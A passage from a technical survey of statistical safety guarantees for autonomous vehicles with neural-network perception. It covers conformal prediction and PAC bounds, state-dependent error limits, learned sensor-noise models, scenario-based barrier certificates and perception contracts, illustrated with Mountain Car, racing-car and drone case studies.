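To see why the next error seldom exceeds $C$, add it to the list. If all $n+1$ errors are independent draws from one distribution, the new one is equally likely to land in any of the $n+1$ positions. It is therefore among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$. A new error above $C$ has at least $k$ held-out errors below it, so it cannot be among the $k$ smallest. Hence

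$$\Pr(\text{next error} \le C) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

This derivation does not depend on the design of the network or the shape of the error distribution. Lindemann and colleagues add that, for continuous distributions, the probability is also at most $1-\varepsilon+1/(n+1)$, so the limit is barely larger than necessary. Position $k$ exists only if $n \ge (1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, which means at least 19 errors for $\varepsilon = 0.05$, and with fewer the limit is infinite.

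This version is called split conformal prediction because it divides the data between training and calibration, the step that sets the limit. Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both, but it has to train a new network for every candidate answer.

### Averaged and PAC guarantees

This guarantee is an average over held-out sets, and the limit from any one set may be too low. A limit's coverage is the chance that the next error stays within it. If the error distribution is continuous, coverage varies across held-out sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters $k$ and $n+1-k$. For $n=99$ errors and $k=95$, its mean is 0.95 and its standard deviation is about 0.02. About 45% of held-out sets give a limit with coverage below 95%.

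To get a PAC bound, one chooses a higher position, so that the coverage falls below $1-\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\delta$. From the Beta distribution, this requires

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-k}\binom{n}{i}\,\varepsilon^{i}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i} \le \delta .$$

The left side is the sum used earlier for a test with failures, with the $n-k$ held-out errors above the limit replacing the failed images. The engineers now fix the position before looking at the data, and the data determine the threshold.

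With 1,000 held-out errors and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the averaged guarantee uses the 951st smallest error as its bound. A PAC bound with 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), computed from the exact binomial sum, uses the 962nd. Lindemann and colleagues give two simpler formulas that avoid the sum. The one from Hoeffding's inequality adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to $1-\varepsilon$ and uses the 990th, while one designed for small $\varepsilon$ uses the 975th. Since the exact sum moves the bound by only 11 positions, there's little reason to use the averaged guarantee in a safety proof.

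### One score for a whole run

A safety proof requires the error limit to hold at every step. The simplest method computes a separate limit for each step and divides the allowed failure probability among them. A total of 0.05 over 100 steps leaves 0.0005 for each step, which requires at least $0.9995/0.0005 = 1{,}999$ complete runs, each contributing one error per step. With 1,999 runs, the limit at each step is the largest error observed at that step. To be 95% confident that all hundred limits meet their 0.0005 failure probability, engineers would need about 15,200 runs.

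Recording runs instead of single images solves a distribution problem with the simple bound $\beta + T\varepsilon$. In a closed-loop run, earlier errors have already moved the car by step 60, so the errors recorded at that step have the right distribution. This works only if the recorded runs use the controller that the proof covers.

Complete runs also make the division by 100 unnecessary. Let $e_t$ be the size of the error at step $t$, and give each run the single score

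$$R = \max_{t}\; \alpha_t\, e_t ,$$

with positive weights $\alpha_t$. Conformal prediction on these scores gives one threshold $C$. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the next run has a score of at most $C$, and then its error is at most $C/\alpha_t$ at every step. Errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, because the method compares only whole runs, and 19 runs are again enough for a finite limit at $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

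The weights keep large errors at a few steps from raising the limit at all the others. Suppose errors reach 5 cm in the first half of a run and 50 cm in the second half. With equal weights, the limit is about 50 cm throughout. If the first half has ten times the weight of the second, the limit is about 5 cm in the first half and 50 cm in the second.

*Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) chooses the weights by optimisation. It divides the held-out runs into two groups, using one to find the weights that give the tightest limits and the other to compute $C$. The groups are separate because weights fitted to a set of runs would make the errors in that set look too small. The optimisation replaces the maximum and the sorting step with linear constraints and conditions that one of two quantities must be zero.

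### Limits that depend on the state

Time is often a poor predictor of error size. For example, LiDAR may work badly near a corner. Cars that start at different points reach the corner at different time steps, so a bound that depends on time has to be large at all of those steps. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the bound depend on the state. The later paper by Geng and colleagues extends the method to regions in several dimensions.

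Both papers write the perception output as $y_t = g(x_t) + v_t$ and divide the state space into $M$ regions $S_1,\dots,S_M$. For each recorded run, they take the largest error in each region. Conformal prediction uses these maximum errors to set a limit $\eta_i$ for each region, and the probability that a run's error exceeds $\eta_i$ anywhere in $S_i$ is at most $\varepsilon_i$. The $\varepsilon_i$ sum to $\varepsilon$.

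The failure probability is now divided among regions instead of time steps, and there are usually far fewer regions. Dividing a failure probability of 0.05 equally among seven regions requires at least 139 runs through each region. Setting a separate limit for each of 90 time steps would require 1,799 runs.

Lindemann and colleagues describe a smoother alternative, in which a second network predicts the error's size and the score is the actual error divided by this prediction. Regions with constant limits are cruder but easy to encode in a reachability tool.

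### Choosing the regions

The region boundaries should keep the reachable sets small, but computing reachable sets for every possible choice would take far too long. Geng and colleagues instead minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\sum_{x_{j,t}\in S_i} \gamma^{t}\, w_i\, \eta_i ,$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the state of run $j$ at step $t$, $w_i$ is the number of recorded states in region $i$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Large limits therefore cost more in regions that the system visits often. They also cost more early in a run, because an early error has more time to grow during the calculation.

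All regions are boxes, formed by cutting the state space at points along each axis. A genetic algorithm starts with 1,000 random sets of cuts, then keeps the better half and combines and alters them, repeating this for 100 generations. The earlier paper gave every region the same share $\varepsilon_i$, but Geng and colleagues also let the algorithm choose the shares, so that a region with a few very large errors can have a larger share and a much lower limit.

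As with the time weights, one group of runs determines the regions and another the limits. Some boxes contain no recorded states, but a reachable set may still extend into them. Geng and colleagues merge each empty box with a neighbouring region and use that region's limit there. Nobody has measured the error in the empty box, but the guarantee is about runs drawn from the same distribution as the recorded ones, and such runs seldom go there.

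### Taylor models and branching

The researchers compute the reachable sets with their own tool, Verisig, which represents sets by Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function $f$ is a polynomial $p$ together with an interval $I$, such that $f(x)$ lies in $p(x)+I$ for every $x$ in a given range. For example, the polynomial $x - x^3/6$ and an interval of ±0.0003 form a Taylor model of the sine function for angles between −0.5 and 0.5 radians.

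The polynomial keeps track of how quantities depend on each other, which plain intervals do not. Suppose the car's distance $x$ from the lane centre is between −1 and 1 metre and the controller removes half of it. Interval arithmetic treats the distance and the correction as unrelated, so it puts the new distance between −1.5 and 1.5 metres. With polynomials, the tool subtracts $x/2$ from $x$ and gets $x/2$, which is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres.

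At each step, Verisig starts from the Taylor model of the state, computes $g(x_t)$ and adds the interval $[-\eta_i, \eta_i]$ for the perception error. It passes the result through the controller and then through the equations of motion. Approximation errors collect in the interval part of the Taylor model. When this part gets too large, Verisig replaces the model with a linear polynomial that covers the same range and has no interval part, an operation called shrink-wrapping.

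When a reachable set spans several regions with different error limits, the tool splits the calculation into one branch for each region, and each branch may split again later. Waite and colleagues delete a branch if another branch contains it. In their test with seven regions, this cut the average computing time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the reachable sets.

Geng and colleagues go further and cap the number of branches. When there are too many, the algorithm groups those whose centres lie close together. For each group, it averages the polynomials and widens the interval until the new Taylor model contains every member. Merging only adds states, so the proof remains valid, but the reachable sets get larger.

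### The final theorem

Let $\eta(x)$ be the error limit in the region that contains $x$. By the union bound over regions, some error in a run exceeds its limit with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The reachable sets $X_t$ contain every state that the system can reach with errors within the limits, so the true state can leave them only after an error has exceeded its limit. Therefore

$$\Pr\big[\,x_t \in X_t \text{ for all } t \le T\,\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

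If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, a run is unsafe with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound does not have the factor $T$ of the simple bound, because $\varepsilon$ covers the whole run.

Both papers use the averaged form of conformal prediction, so their $1-\varepsilon$ is not yet a PAC bound. Correcting this would require only a small change. With 1,500 runs through each of seven regions and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the averaged method sets each limit at the tenth-largest score. Each limit would have to be the fourth-largest score instead for all seven to hold together with 95% confidence.

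### A mountain car with blurred images

Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to roll up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. One network estimates the car's position from a 400-by-600-pixel image, and another controls the engine. The controller receives the true velocity, because a single image doesn't show it.

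The researchers trained the perception network on images with varying contrast, then recorded 4,000 runs with blurred images. The blur made the errors much larger in some positions than in others. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the error limits and 2,000 for testing. The blur, which they describe as a distribution shift, was missing only from the training images. The held-out and test runs have the same blur, so ordinary conformal prediction applies, without the wider limits that Lindemann and colleagues describe for a shift after calibration.

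The track is 1.8 units long. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, Waite and colleagues report the largest reachable set over 90 steps and the average computing time:

| Error limit | Largest reachable set | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One limit everywhere | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| One limit per time step | 0.225 | 17 minutes |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 35 minutes |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 162 minutes |
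| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 87 minutes |

With a single error bound everywhere, the car could be anywhere on half of the track, a set too large to be useful in most proofs. Using seven optimised regions reduces the set to about an eighth of that size but takes five times as long to compute. The placement of the boundaries matters as much as the number of regions. Five equal regions gave a set of 0.520, more than twice the 0.230 from four regions.

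The advantage over limits that depend on time is less certain. Geng and colleagues repeated the experiment with more runs for fitting the time weights, which lowered the time-based method's largest set to 0.177. Summed over all 90 steps, the sets from seven regions were still a fifth smaller than the time-based ones. However, the verification took 256 hours instead of 48, and with only two or three regions the new method did worse than the best time-based one. All errors stayed within the limits in 95.2% of test runs with seven regions and 94.2% with the time-based method, both close to the required 95%.

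### A racing car in a corner

The second case study by Geng and colleagues uses a model of a tenth-scale racing car taking a corner in a hallway. A network uses 21 LiDAR distances to estimate how far the car is from its planned path and how far its heading is off. A particle filter, which tracks 2,000 guesses about the car's position, then refines the estimate. The controller always steers fully left or fully right. The researchers recorded 4,000 five-second runs of 50 steps each and again set $\varepsilon = 0.05$. They used 1,000 runs to choose the regions, 1,000 to set the limits and 2,000 for testing.

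Region-based limits improved the results only slightly, although most perception errors occurred near the corner. Their best total reachable area was 2.456 square metres, against 2.469 for the best time-based limits, and the calculation took 212 hours instead of 195. The proof also guarantees a distance of 20.95 cm from the wall, about a centimetre more than any time-based result. Both methods prove that the car misses the wall, so the improvement didn't change the safety result. Geng and colleagues report no result for a single limit applied everywhere.

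The gain may be small partly because the regional limits were too cautious. In the test runs, all errors stayed within them 97.5% of the time, although the target was 95%. Geng and colleagues suspect that the union bound over regions caused this excess, and they suggest optimising weights for the regions, as the time-based method does for the time steps.

Most of the branching came from the controller. When the reachable set contained both states that call for full left and states that call for full right, the tool had to follow both. The cap on branches therefore had a large effect on the computing time:

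| Maximum number of branches | Total reachable area | Guaranteed distance from the wall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 hours |
| 50 | 3.063 m² | 19.92 cm | 74 hours |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 hours |
| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 212 hours |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 hours |

A hundred branches are enough to bound the car's minimum distance from the wall, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the branches have multiplied. More branches only tighten the reachable sets later in the run, so the last 200 hours of computing did not improve this bound.

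### Rare errors treated as constant

A bound on error size does not limit how often large errors occur. Reachability analysis therefore allows for the largest permitted error at every step, always in the worst direction, even if the real system makes such an error once in a hundred frames.

Suppose the toy lane-keeper's error stays within 20 cm in 99% of frames and is a metre in the rest, independently from frame to frame. About 63% of runs of 100 steps contain at least one bad frame, so a limit that holds for 95% of runs has to be a metre. With that limit, the proof fails at the third step. Yet a car that is 20 cm from the centre moves out to at most 60 cm after one bad frame and returns to 40 cm after the next good one. It can leave the lane only after three bad frames in a row, which happens in about one run in 10,000. A model checker that uses the error probabilities would show this.

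Geng and colleagues explain why they prefer reachability analysis to probabilistic model checking, though they do not discuss this example. A model checker needs an explicit, low-dimensional probabilistic model, which is hard to build for a system with complex perception and continuous motion. Setting a separate limit for each region also weakens the objection, since a large error near the corner no longer raises the limit on the straight.

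Bad frames may not be independent. If low sun blinds the camera for half a second, three bad frames in a row are almost as common as a single one, and the figure of one run in 10,000 is far too low. The reachable sets are still valid, because they allow for any pattern of errors within the limit.

The choice therefore depends on how errors cluster. Errors that affect well under 5% of runs can exceed the limit without invalidating the proof. If large errors last for many frames, treating them as constant is fairly accurate. The method loses the most precision when large errors are brief and isolated but occur in many runs.

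Longer runs and stricter guarantees make this loss worse. A failure probability of 0.05 per corner leaves no guarantee after twenty corners. Lowering it to 0.001 with nine regions requires at least 8,999 runs through each region, and the limits must then include errors that occur in only one run in 9,000.

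## Learned models of the noise itself

A bound on perception error applies to only one network. If engineers retrain the network, they have to record its errors again, even though the glare, blur and reflections that caused the errors have not changed. A model of the glare, blur and reflections could be reused when engineers change the network, redesign the controller or try to prove a different property. However, the proof again has to include the network and the measurement it processes, which consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

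### An ideal sensor plus learned noise

In their 2023 paper, Waite and colleagues divide the sensor function $S$ into two parts. An ideal model $S_0$, taken from physics or a simulator, gives the measurement under perfect conditions. A noise model $N$, learned from recordings of the real sensor, turns this into a realistic measurement:

$$z_t = N\big(x_t,\; S_0(x_t),\; s_t\big),$$

where $s_t$ is the strength of the noise, such as the amount of blur. Since the ideal model supplies most of the measurement, the learned part can be small and needs less data. The same ideal model of a road also works with one noise model for fresh lane markings and another for worn ones.

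Waite and colleagues call noise benign if it changes slowly from one state to the next. Such noise may still be large. Dusk darkens every pixel, for example, but in much the same way wherever the car is, so a network learns it easily. (Their formal definition is looser than this description. It only requires the noise at nearby states to differ by some finite amount, which is true of any sensor with a limited range.)

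The researchers call noise adversarial if it changes abruptly, although no opponent is involved. For example, a LiDAR ray that hits a metal door at one angle returns the true distance. At a slightly different angle, it bounces away and the sensor reports its maximum range. A neural network is a continuous function, so a network trained to generate such scans would also generate every distance in between, and the verifier would have to prove safety for scans that never occur. The researchers instead train a classifier to mark the rays likely to bounce away. The noise model sets those rays to the maximum range and leaves the others unchanged. To label the training data, the researchers mark each recorded ray that differs from the ideal one by more than a threshold.

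### Why pixel distance misleads

Pixel-by-pixel comparison with real images can penalize a noise model more for a slight change in brightness than for leaving out the car. The mountain-car images in the 2023 paper have 20 by 30 pixels. Making all 600 pixels brighter by 5% of the full range leaves the car in plain view but changes the image by 30 units in total, whereas deleting a car that covers 20 pixels changes it by at most 20. Comparing LiDAR scans ray by ray has the same problem. If the model deflects the ray next to the right one, both rays count as wrong, but the car may steer exactly as before.

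Waite and colleagues therefore evaluate the noise model by its effects on the system, using three measures. The first is the difference between the positions estimated from the real image and from the modelled one. The second is the corresponding difference in the controller's output. The third compares the share of unsafe runs in reality with the share in simulations that use the noise model.

The first two measures could yield a PAC bound. The difference in estimated position is a single number, so the methods for held-out errors apply to it unchanged, and the verifier can then allow for an error up to the resulting limit in every position estimate. Nothing similar works for the images themselves. Even if each of the 600 pixels could only be black or white, there would be more than $10^{180}$ possible images. Any practical sample contains almost none of them, so the probability of each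 image cannot be estimated by counting how often it appears. Without further assumptions, nobody can usefully bound the difference between the real distribution of images and the modelled one.

The bound on position loses part of the original advantage because it holds only for the estimator that produced the positions. Engineers can compute a bound for a new estimator from the same recorded images, without driving again, as long as they did not train the estimator on those images. A new controller is a bigger problem because it may take the car to places where few of the images were recorded.

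### A simulated car and a real one

For Mountain Car, Waite and colleagues trained noise models for contrast and blur on 82,000 simulated images. Because the simulator is a black box, they also had to train a network to generate the ideal images. In 2,000 test runs, the position estimated from a modelled image was always within 0.09 (5% of the track) of the position estimated from the true image. They do not calculate a PAC bound, but one is easy to add. If the runs are independent, then at 95% confidence at most 0.15% of further runs would exceed the largest observed difference at any step.

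The researchers proved that the car gets up the hill for every modelled image in the stated range of contrast and blur. A bound of 0.09 on the error in the position estimates would be useful, but they did not include that error in the proof, so nobody knows whether the proof would still hold with it.

Keeping the image in the proof also made the calculation slow. For blur alone, the researchers divided the starting positions and blur levels into 2,057 pieces, and each piece took 17 hours on average. The later mountain-car study replaced the image with limits on position error, and its average was under three hours, although the two tasks were not identical.

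The racing car is a harder test because its LiDAR data are real. The researchers trained on data from all 115 earlier runs, which left no separate test set. The noise model they chose for the proof got all 21 rays right in 87% of scans. On average, the steering angle computed from a modelled scan was close to the one from the real scan, but sometimes the two differed by 30 degrees, the whole control range. A limit that covers such differences would allow any steering angle, so a worst-case proof could not use it. A PAC bound for this noise would probably have to limit how often large differences occur, as the model checkers do.

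As a substitute for a test set, the researchers compared crashes of the real car with crashes in simulation, using four controllers and no denoiser (a network that turns noisy scans back into ideal ones):

| Controller | Safe runs of the real car | Safe runs in simulation with learned noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 88% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 0% | 29% |

Waite and colleagues consider the numbers very close. That is fair for the first three controllers, but the simulation was too optimistic for all four, which is the wrong direction for an error in a safety proof. A larger classifier did not fix this, even though it got every training scan right. It predicted 97% for controller 1 and 74% for controller 2.

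The final proof shows that the car, using controller 2 with a denoiser, takes the corner safely from a range of starting positions. The proof holds for the modelled reflections, but how often real reflections differ from them cannot be bounded because there is no held-out data.

### Proofs over generated images

A more direct approach is to let a network generate the whole image. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) trained an image generator on simulated data in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*. The generator takes the state $x$ and a few extra numbers $w$ that vary the image's appearance, and outputs an image $G(x,w)$. Connecting the generator to the perception network and the controller gives one larger network that maps a few inputs to an action, so the verifier doesn't have to consider arbitrary combinations of pixel values.

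Waite and colleagues object that this work does not account for the difference between the generator's images and real ones. The proof covers only the images that $G$ produces while $w$ stays within a chosen range. If a plastic bag blows across the lane and no value of $w$ produces an image of one, the proof does not cover what the car does. A PAC bound would have to limit the probability that a real image lies outside the set of images that the proof covers.

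Taken literally, this probability is close to 1. The generator's images form at most a four-dimensional surface, with two numbers for the state and two for the appearance, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and a real photograph almost never lies exactly on it. Engineers could obtain a bound by again comparing consequences, here the perception outputs, instead of the images themselves. For each held-out image, they could search for a $w$ in the chosen range such that the perception outputs for the real and the generated image differ by at most $\eta$, and count the image as a failure if they find none. Missing a match would only make the failure count too high, which is safe. The count would give a PAC bound on the share of new images that lack a match, and the proof would have to allow for an additional perception error of $\eta$.

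### The scenario approach

Noise also affects the motion, as when wind pushes a drone off its path. A gust has only a few dimensions, so one can compute a bound from recorded gusts without modeling their distribution.

Suppose engineers choose the narrowest interval that contains the strengths of $n$ recorded gusts. Only the weakest and the strongest gust determine this interval. A new gust falls outside it only if it is the weakest or the strongest of all $n+1$, which happens with probability $2/(n+1)$. The scenario approach extends this argument to convex optimisation problems, in which every sample adds a constraint. A solution with $m$ adjustable numbers depends on at most $m$ of the samples, so a new sample violates it with an average probability of at most $m/(n+1)$. For a PAC bound, it is enough to have

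$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\Big).$$

Badings, Abate and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, use this theory to build an IMDP. The next state in their system is a known linear function of the current state and the control action, plus random noise. Each action aims at the centre of a cell, and without noise the system would land exactly there. The researchers add each of $n$ noise samples to this centre and count the number $k$ that land in a given cell. Their theorem states that, with confidence $1-\delta$, the true probability of landing in that cell lies between the solutions $\underline p$ and $\overline p$ of

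$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\underline p^{\,i}(1-\underline p)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{2n}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\overline p^{\,i}(1-\overline p)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{2n},$$

with $\underline p = 0$ if $k=0$ and $\overline p = 1$ if $k=n$. If 34 of 100 samples land in the cell and $\delta = 0.01$, the interval runs from 0.174 to 0.538.

These are the equations of the Clopper-Pearson interval with $\delta/n$ in place of $\delta$. For a single cell the division by $n$ is unnecessary, and the ordinary interval would run only from about 0.22 to 0.47. But the complete model in the drone example has up to 24 million transitions, and the algorithm that computes the controller selects favourable ones, so it tends to rely on any interval that errs on the favourable side. All the intervals therefore have to hold simultaneously. With 3,200 samples, ordinary intervals that share $\delta$ among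 24 million transitions would be about a third wider than those of the theorem, at least for probabilities near one half. Badings and colleagues assign probability zero to every cell in which no sample lands, although their formula would allow up to 0.004 at this sample size.

In the main test, a simulated drone has 64 steps to reach a goal in turbulence without hitting an obstacle. Its state consists of three positions and three velocities, divided into 25,515 cells. The researchers started with 25 noise samples and doubled the number until the guaranteed probability of success reached 0.75, which took 3,200 samples. A model that treated the observed frequencies as exact probabilities gave guarantees much higher than the success rate in 10,000 simulated flights, while the guarantees from the intervals stayed below that rate. The computed controller took a short, narrow path between the obstacles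 in weak turbulence and a longer, safer one in strong turbulence.

One set of samples serves every cell and every action because the noise does not depend on the state. This suits turbulence better than perception, where errors do depend on the state. The theorem also needs independent noise at each step, but a real gust lasts for several. Badings and colleagues assume that the controller knows the true state, and they leave measurement noise to future work. (Other researchers replace the separate intervals with an ambiguity set, which contains all noise distributions close to the estimated one.)

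### Barrier certificates from sampled disturbances

A barrier certificate does not need cells, which soon become too numerous when the state has many dimensions. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or negative everywhere outside the safe region. If every step satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge \gamma\, h(x_t)$$

for a fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then $h$ stays positive once it is positive, and the system never leaves the safe region.

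In the toy lane-keeper, the new distance from the lane centre is at most half the old distance $d$ plus half the perception error. Let $h$ be 90 cm minus the distance. If the error is at most 90 cm, the new value of $h$ is at least $90 - d/2 - 45 = (90-d)/2$, which is half the old value. The condition therefore holds with $\gamma = 1/2$, without the need to compute a sequence of reachable sets.

The condition must hold for every possible disturbance, which may be too strict, and the possible disturbances may be unknown. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore impose it only for $n$ sampled disturbances. The equations of motion must be known. In the examples, $h$ is a polynomial with $m$ adjustable coefficients, and an optimiser looks for coefficients that satisfy the condition at every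 state for each sampled disturbance. The researchers derive three bounds on the effect of a new disturbance.

The first bound uses the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of functions is. It equals the largest number of samples that the family can divide into satisfied and violated in every possible way. A very flexible family can fit almost any sample by chance, so it needs more data. The second bound uses the scenario approach and requires $h$ to be linear in its coefficients, as polynomials are.

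The third applies to a different certificate, which restricts only the average of $h$ after a step. This average may exceed the current value $h(x)$ by at most $\lambda$. Because $h$ is at least 1 outside the safe region and never negative inside it, the probability of leaving the region in one step is at most $h(x)+\lambda$. The researchers use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit pure noise, to bound the gap between the sample average and the true average by a tolerance $\tau$.

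| Route | Sufficient number of samples | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension $D$ | $\frac{5}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac{4}{\delta} + D\ln\frac{40}{\varepsilon}\big)$ | One step from a given state |
| Scenario approach | $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\big)$ | $k$ steps from every certified state, with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ |
| Rademacher complexity | $\frac{U^2}{\tau^2}\big(2R + \sqrt{2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}\big)^2$ | One step from a given state |

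In the last formula, $U$ limits the size of the coefficients and $R$ the size of the terms they multiply. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables ($m = 15$), with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the scenario approach requires 4,382 samples and the VC bound about 66,000. With $U = 8$ and $\tau = 0.01$, from the paper's first example, the Rademacher formula requires at least 8.8 million samples. A simulator can supply that many disturbances in seconds, which a test vehicle cannot do.

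For general dynamics, only the scenario approach covers several steps. The other two bounds hold for each state separately. A run passes through many states, and a sample that is adequate for one state may be inadequate for another, so the confidence for a single state does not apply to the whole run.

In the first example, a certificate that holds for every possible disturbance covers 45% of the safe region. The sampled version with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ covers 65% and guarantees five safe steps with probability 0.951. Over 100 steps, the guarantee falls to 0.37. Raising it to 0.98 would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0002 and some 220,000 samples. The bound thus weakens with run length much as $\beta + T\varepsilon$ does. For a model of a jet engine, Wu and colleagues found no certificate of this kind even with $\varepsilon = 0.99$. The averaged certificate worked there, with $\lambda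 = 0.048$, compared with 0.038 for a calculation that used the true distribution.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, avoid the decline in the safety bound over time. They first compute, without using samples, a core region that the system cannot leave under any disturbance in a known range. They then use the scenario approach to show that, with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$, the system safely reaches the core within $K$ steps and stays safe from then on. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $K = 25$, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.975.

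They also prove that such a core is necessary. If the disturbance can come close to every value in its range with positive probability, a system without a core has no chance of staying safe forever, wherever it starts. In the toy lane-keeper, for example, if the error can reach a metre, however rarely, enough such errors will eventually occur in a row to push the car out of the lane. A guarantee without a time limit therefore requires a hard bound on the disturbance, which no finite sample can establish.

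### States that nobody sampled

The multi-step certificates require known equations of motion, but the one-step certificate in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) requires only recorded pairs of consecutive states. In principle, the black box could therefore include the camera, the network and the car.

The guarantee then exempts some states. With confidence $1-\delta$, at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe region have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of being safe after the next step. To derive this, the researchers bound the probability that a random state and a random disturbance together violate the certificate by $\alpha_1\alpha_2$. If more than a share $\alpha_1$ of the states had a violation probability above $\alpha_2$, the combined probability would exceed this product. The scenario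 approach therefore needs

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\alpha_1\alpha_2}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\Big)$$

samples, or about 18,300 for $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2 = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.001$ and $m = 15$. If a simulator can restart from the same state many times, a variant of the method draws several disturbances for each state and can manage with fewer states.

Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at each step while the system runs, and acknowledge that it does not cover every trajectory. This gap is serious in a closed loop, because the 5% exempt from the guarantee in their examples is a share of the safe region's volume, and a controller might steer the car into that part on every lap.

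Covering all states without knowing the equations requires an assumption about the unknown function between the samples. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) assume in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* that the function is smooth. Gaussian process regression fits a function to noisy data and gives every state an estimate and an uncertainty, which is small near the data and grows away from them. An error bound turns this uncertainty into a limit on the distance between the estimate and the true function. The researchers compute the intervals of an IMDP from these limits and the size of the cells. A model checker then sorts the starting states into those guaranteed to meet the requirement, those guaranteed to fail it, and those left undecided.

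The error bound requires the true function to belong to a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of smooth functions determined by the chosen regression method, and requires a limit $B$ on the function's norm, which measures roughly how sharply the function bends. Jackson and colleagues consider the first assumption mild because, for common choices of method, the family contains a close approximation to every continuous function, but an approximation to a steep function may have a very large norm, and the error bound loosens as $B$ grows. Data alone cannot determine $B$, because the function could have a narrow spike between the measured points. Jackson and colleagues derive formal bounds on such constants, which they note many earlier methods only approximate. The measurement noise must also be sub-Gaussian, meaning that very large values become rare at least as fast as under a normal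 distribution, a condition that any bounded noise meets.

The smoothness assumption suits blur and contrast, which change gradually with the state. It doesn't suit reflected LiDAR rays, whose readings jump to the maximum range when the car turns slightly. Standard Gaussian process regression would smooth over the jump. When its settings are fixed, its uncertainty depends on where the data lie and not on the values measured there, so it could report little uncertainty where its error is largest.

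## Proofs without a learned error model

Learned models of errors and noise often rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, such as smoothness between samples or independence between frames. Engineers can avoid such a model by deriving from the safety proof how much perception error the controller tolerates, then testing whether the real perception component stays within that limit. Alternatively, they can run the complete system many times and count the failures.

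### How much error a controller tolerates

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, start from the proof. Their example is again a lane-keeping car. It drives at 2.8 metres per second in a lane 4 metres wide and corrects its steering ten times a second. The proof for perfect perception uses an invariant, a condition that every step preserves. Here the condition is that the tracking error

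$$V = \sqrt{d^2 + \psi^2}$$

never grows, where $d$ is the distance from the lane centre in metres and $\psi$ is the angle between car and lane in radians. An estimate is harmless if the controller's response to it does not increase $V$.

Suppose the car is one metre left of the centre and parallel to the lane. With correct estimates, the controller steers $\arctan(0.45 \times 1/2.8)$, or about 9.1 degrees, to the right. Steering right reduces $V$ and steering left increases it, so an error does harm only if it makes the car steer left. The angle estimate can therefore be wrong by up to 9.1 degrees if the distance estimate is correct. With a correct angle estimate, the controller steers left only when the distance estimate puts the car to the right of the centre, which takes an error of more than one metre.

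The tolerance shrinks as the car approaches the centre. It is 0.9 degrees or 10 cm when the car is 10 cm from the centre, and zero at the centre, because any steering there takes the car out of perfect alignment.

### From tolerances to contracts

A usable limit has to hold for a whole range of states. Hsieh and colleagues divide the states into cells, using between 40 and 160 of them. In each cell, they fit a linear function that predicts the average estimate from the true value, because LaneNet, the network that finds the lane markings, has systematic biases. An optimiser then finds the estimate nearest to this prediction that would break the invariant for at least one state in the cell. The distance between the two is the radius of a circle of safe estimates centred on the prediction, so the data determine where the circle lies and the safety proof determines its size. They call the collection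 of circles a safe approximate abstraction. It is safe by construction, and approximate because real estimates may fall outside the circles.

Circles exclude many tolerable errors. For the car one metre from the centre, the circle has a radius of about 0.16, because metres and radians are weighted equally. It excludes a distance estimate that is 20 cm off, although an error of a metre would be harmless.

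*Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) represents a perception contract as a decision tree. The contract is a set of pairs of true and estimated values for which acting on the estimate preserves the invariant. A learning algorithm proposes a tree that contains all the harmless pairs from a set of training images. A solver then searches the tree for a pair that breaks the invariant and returns any it finds to the algorithm as a counterexample. These two steps repeat until the solver finds none.

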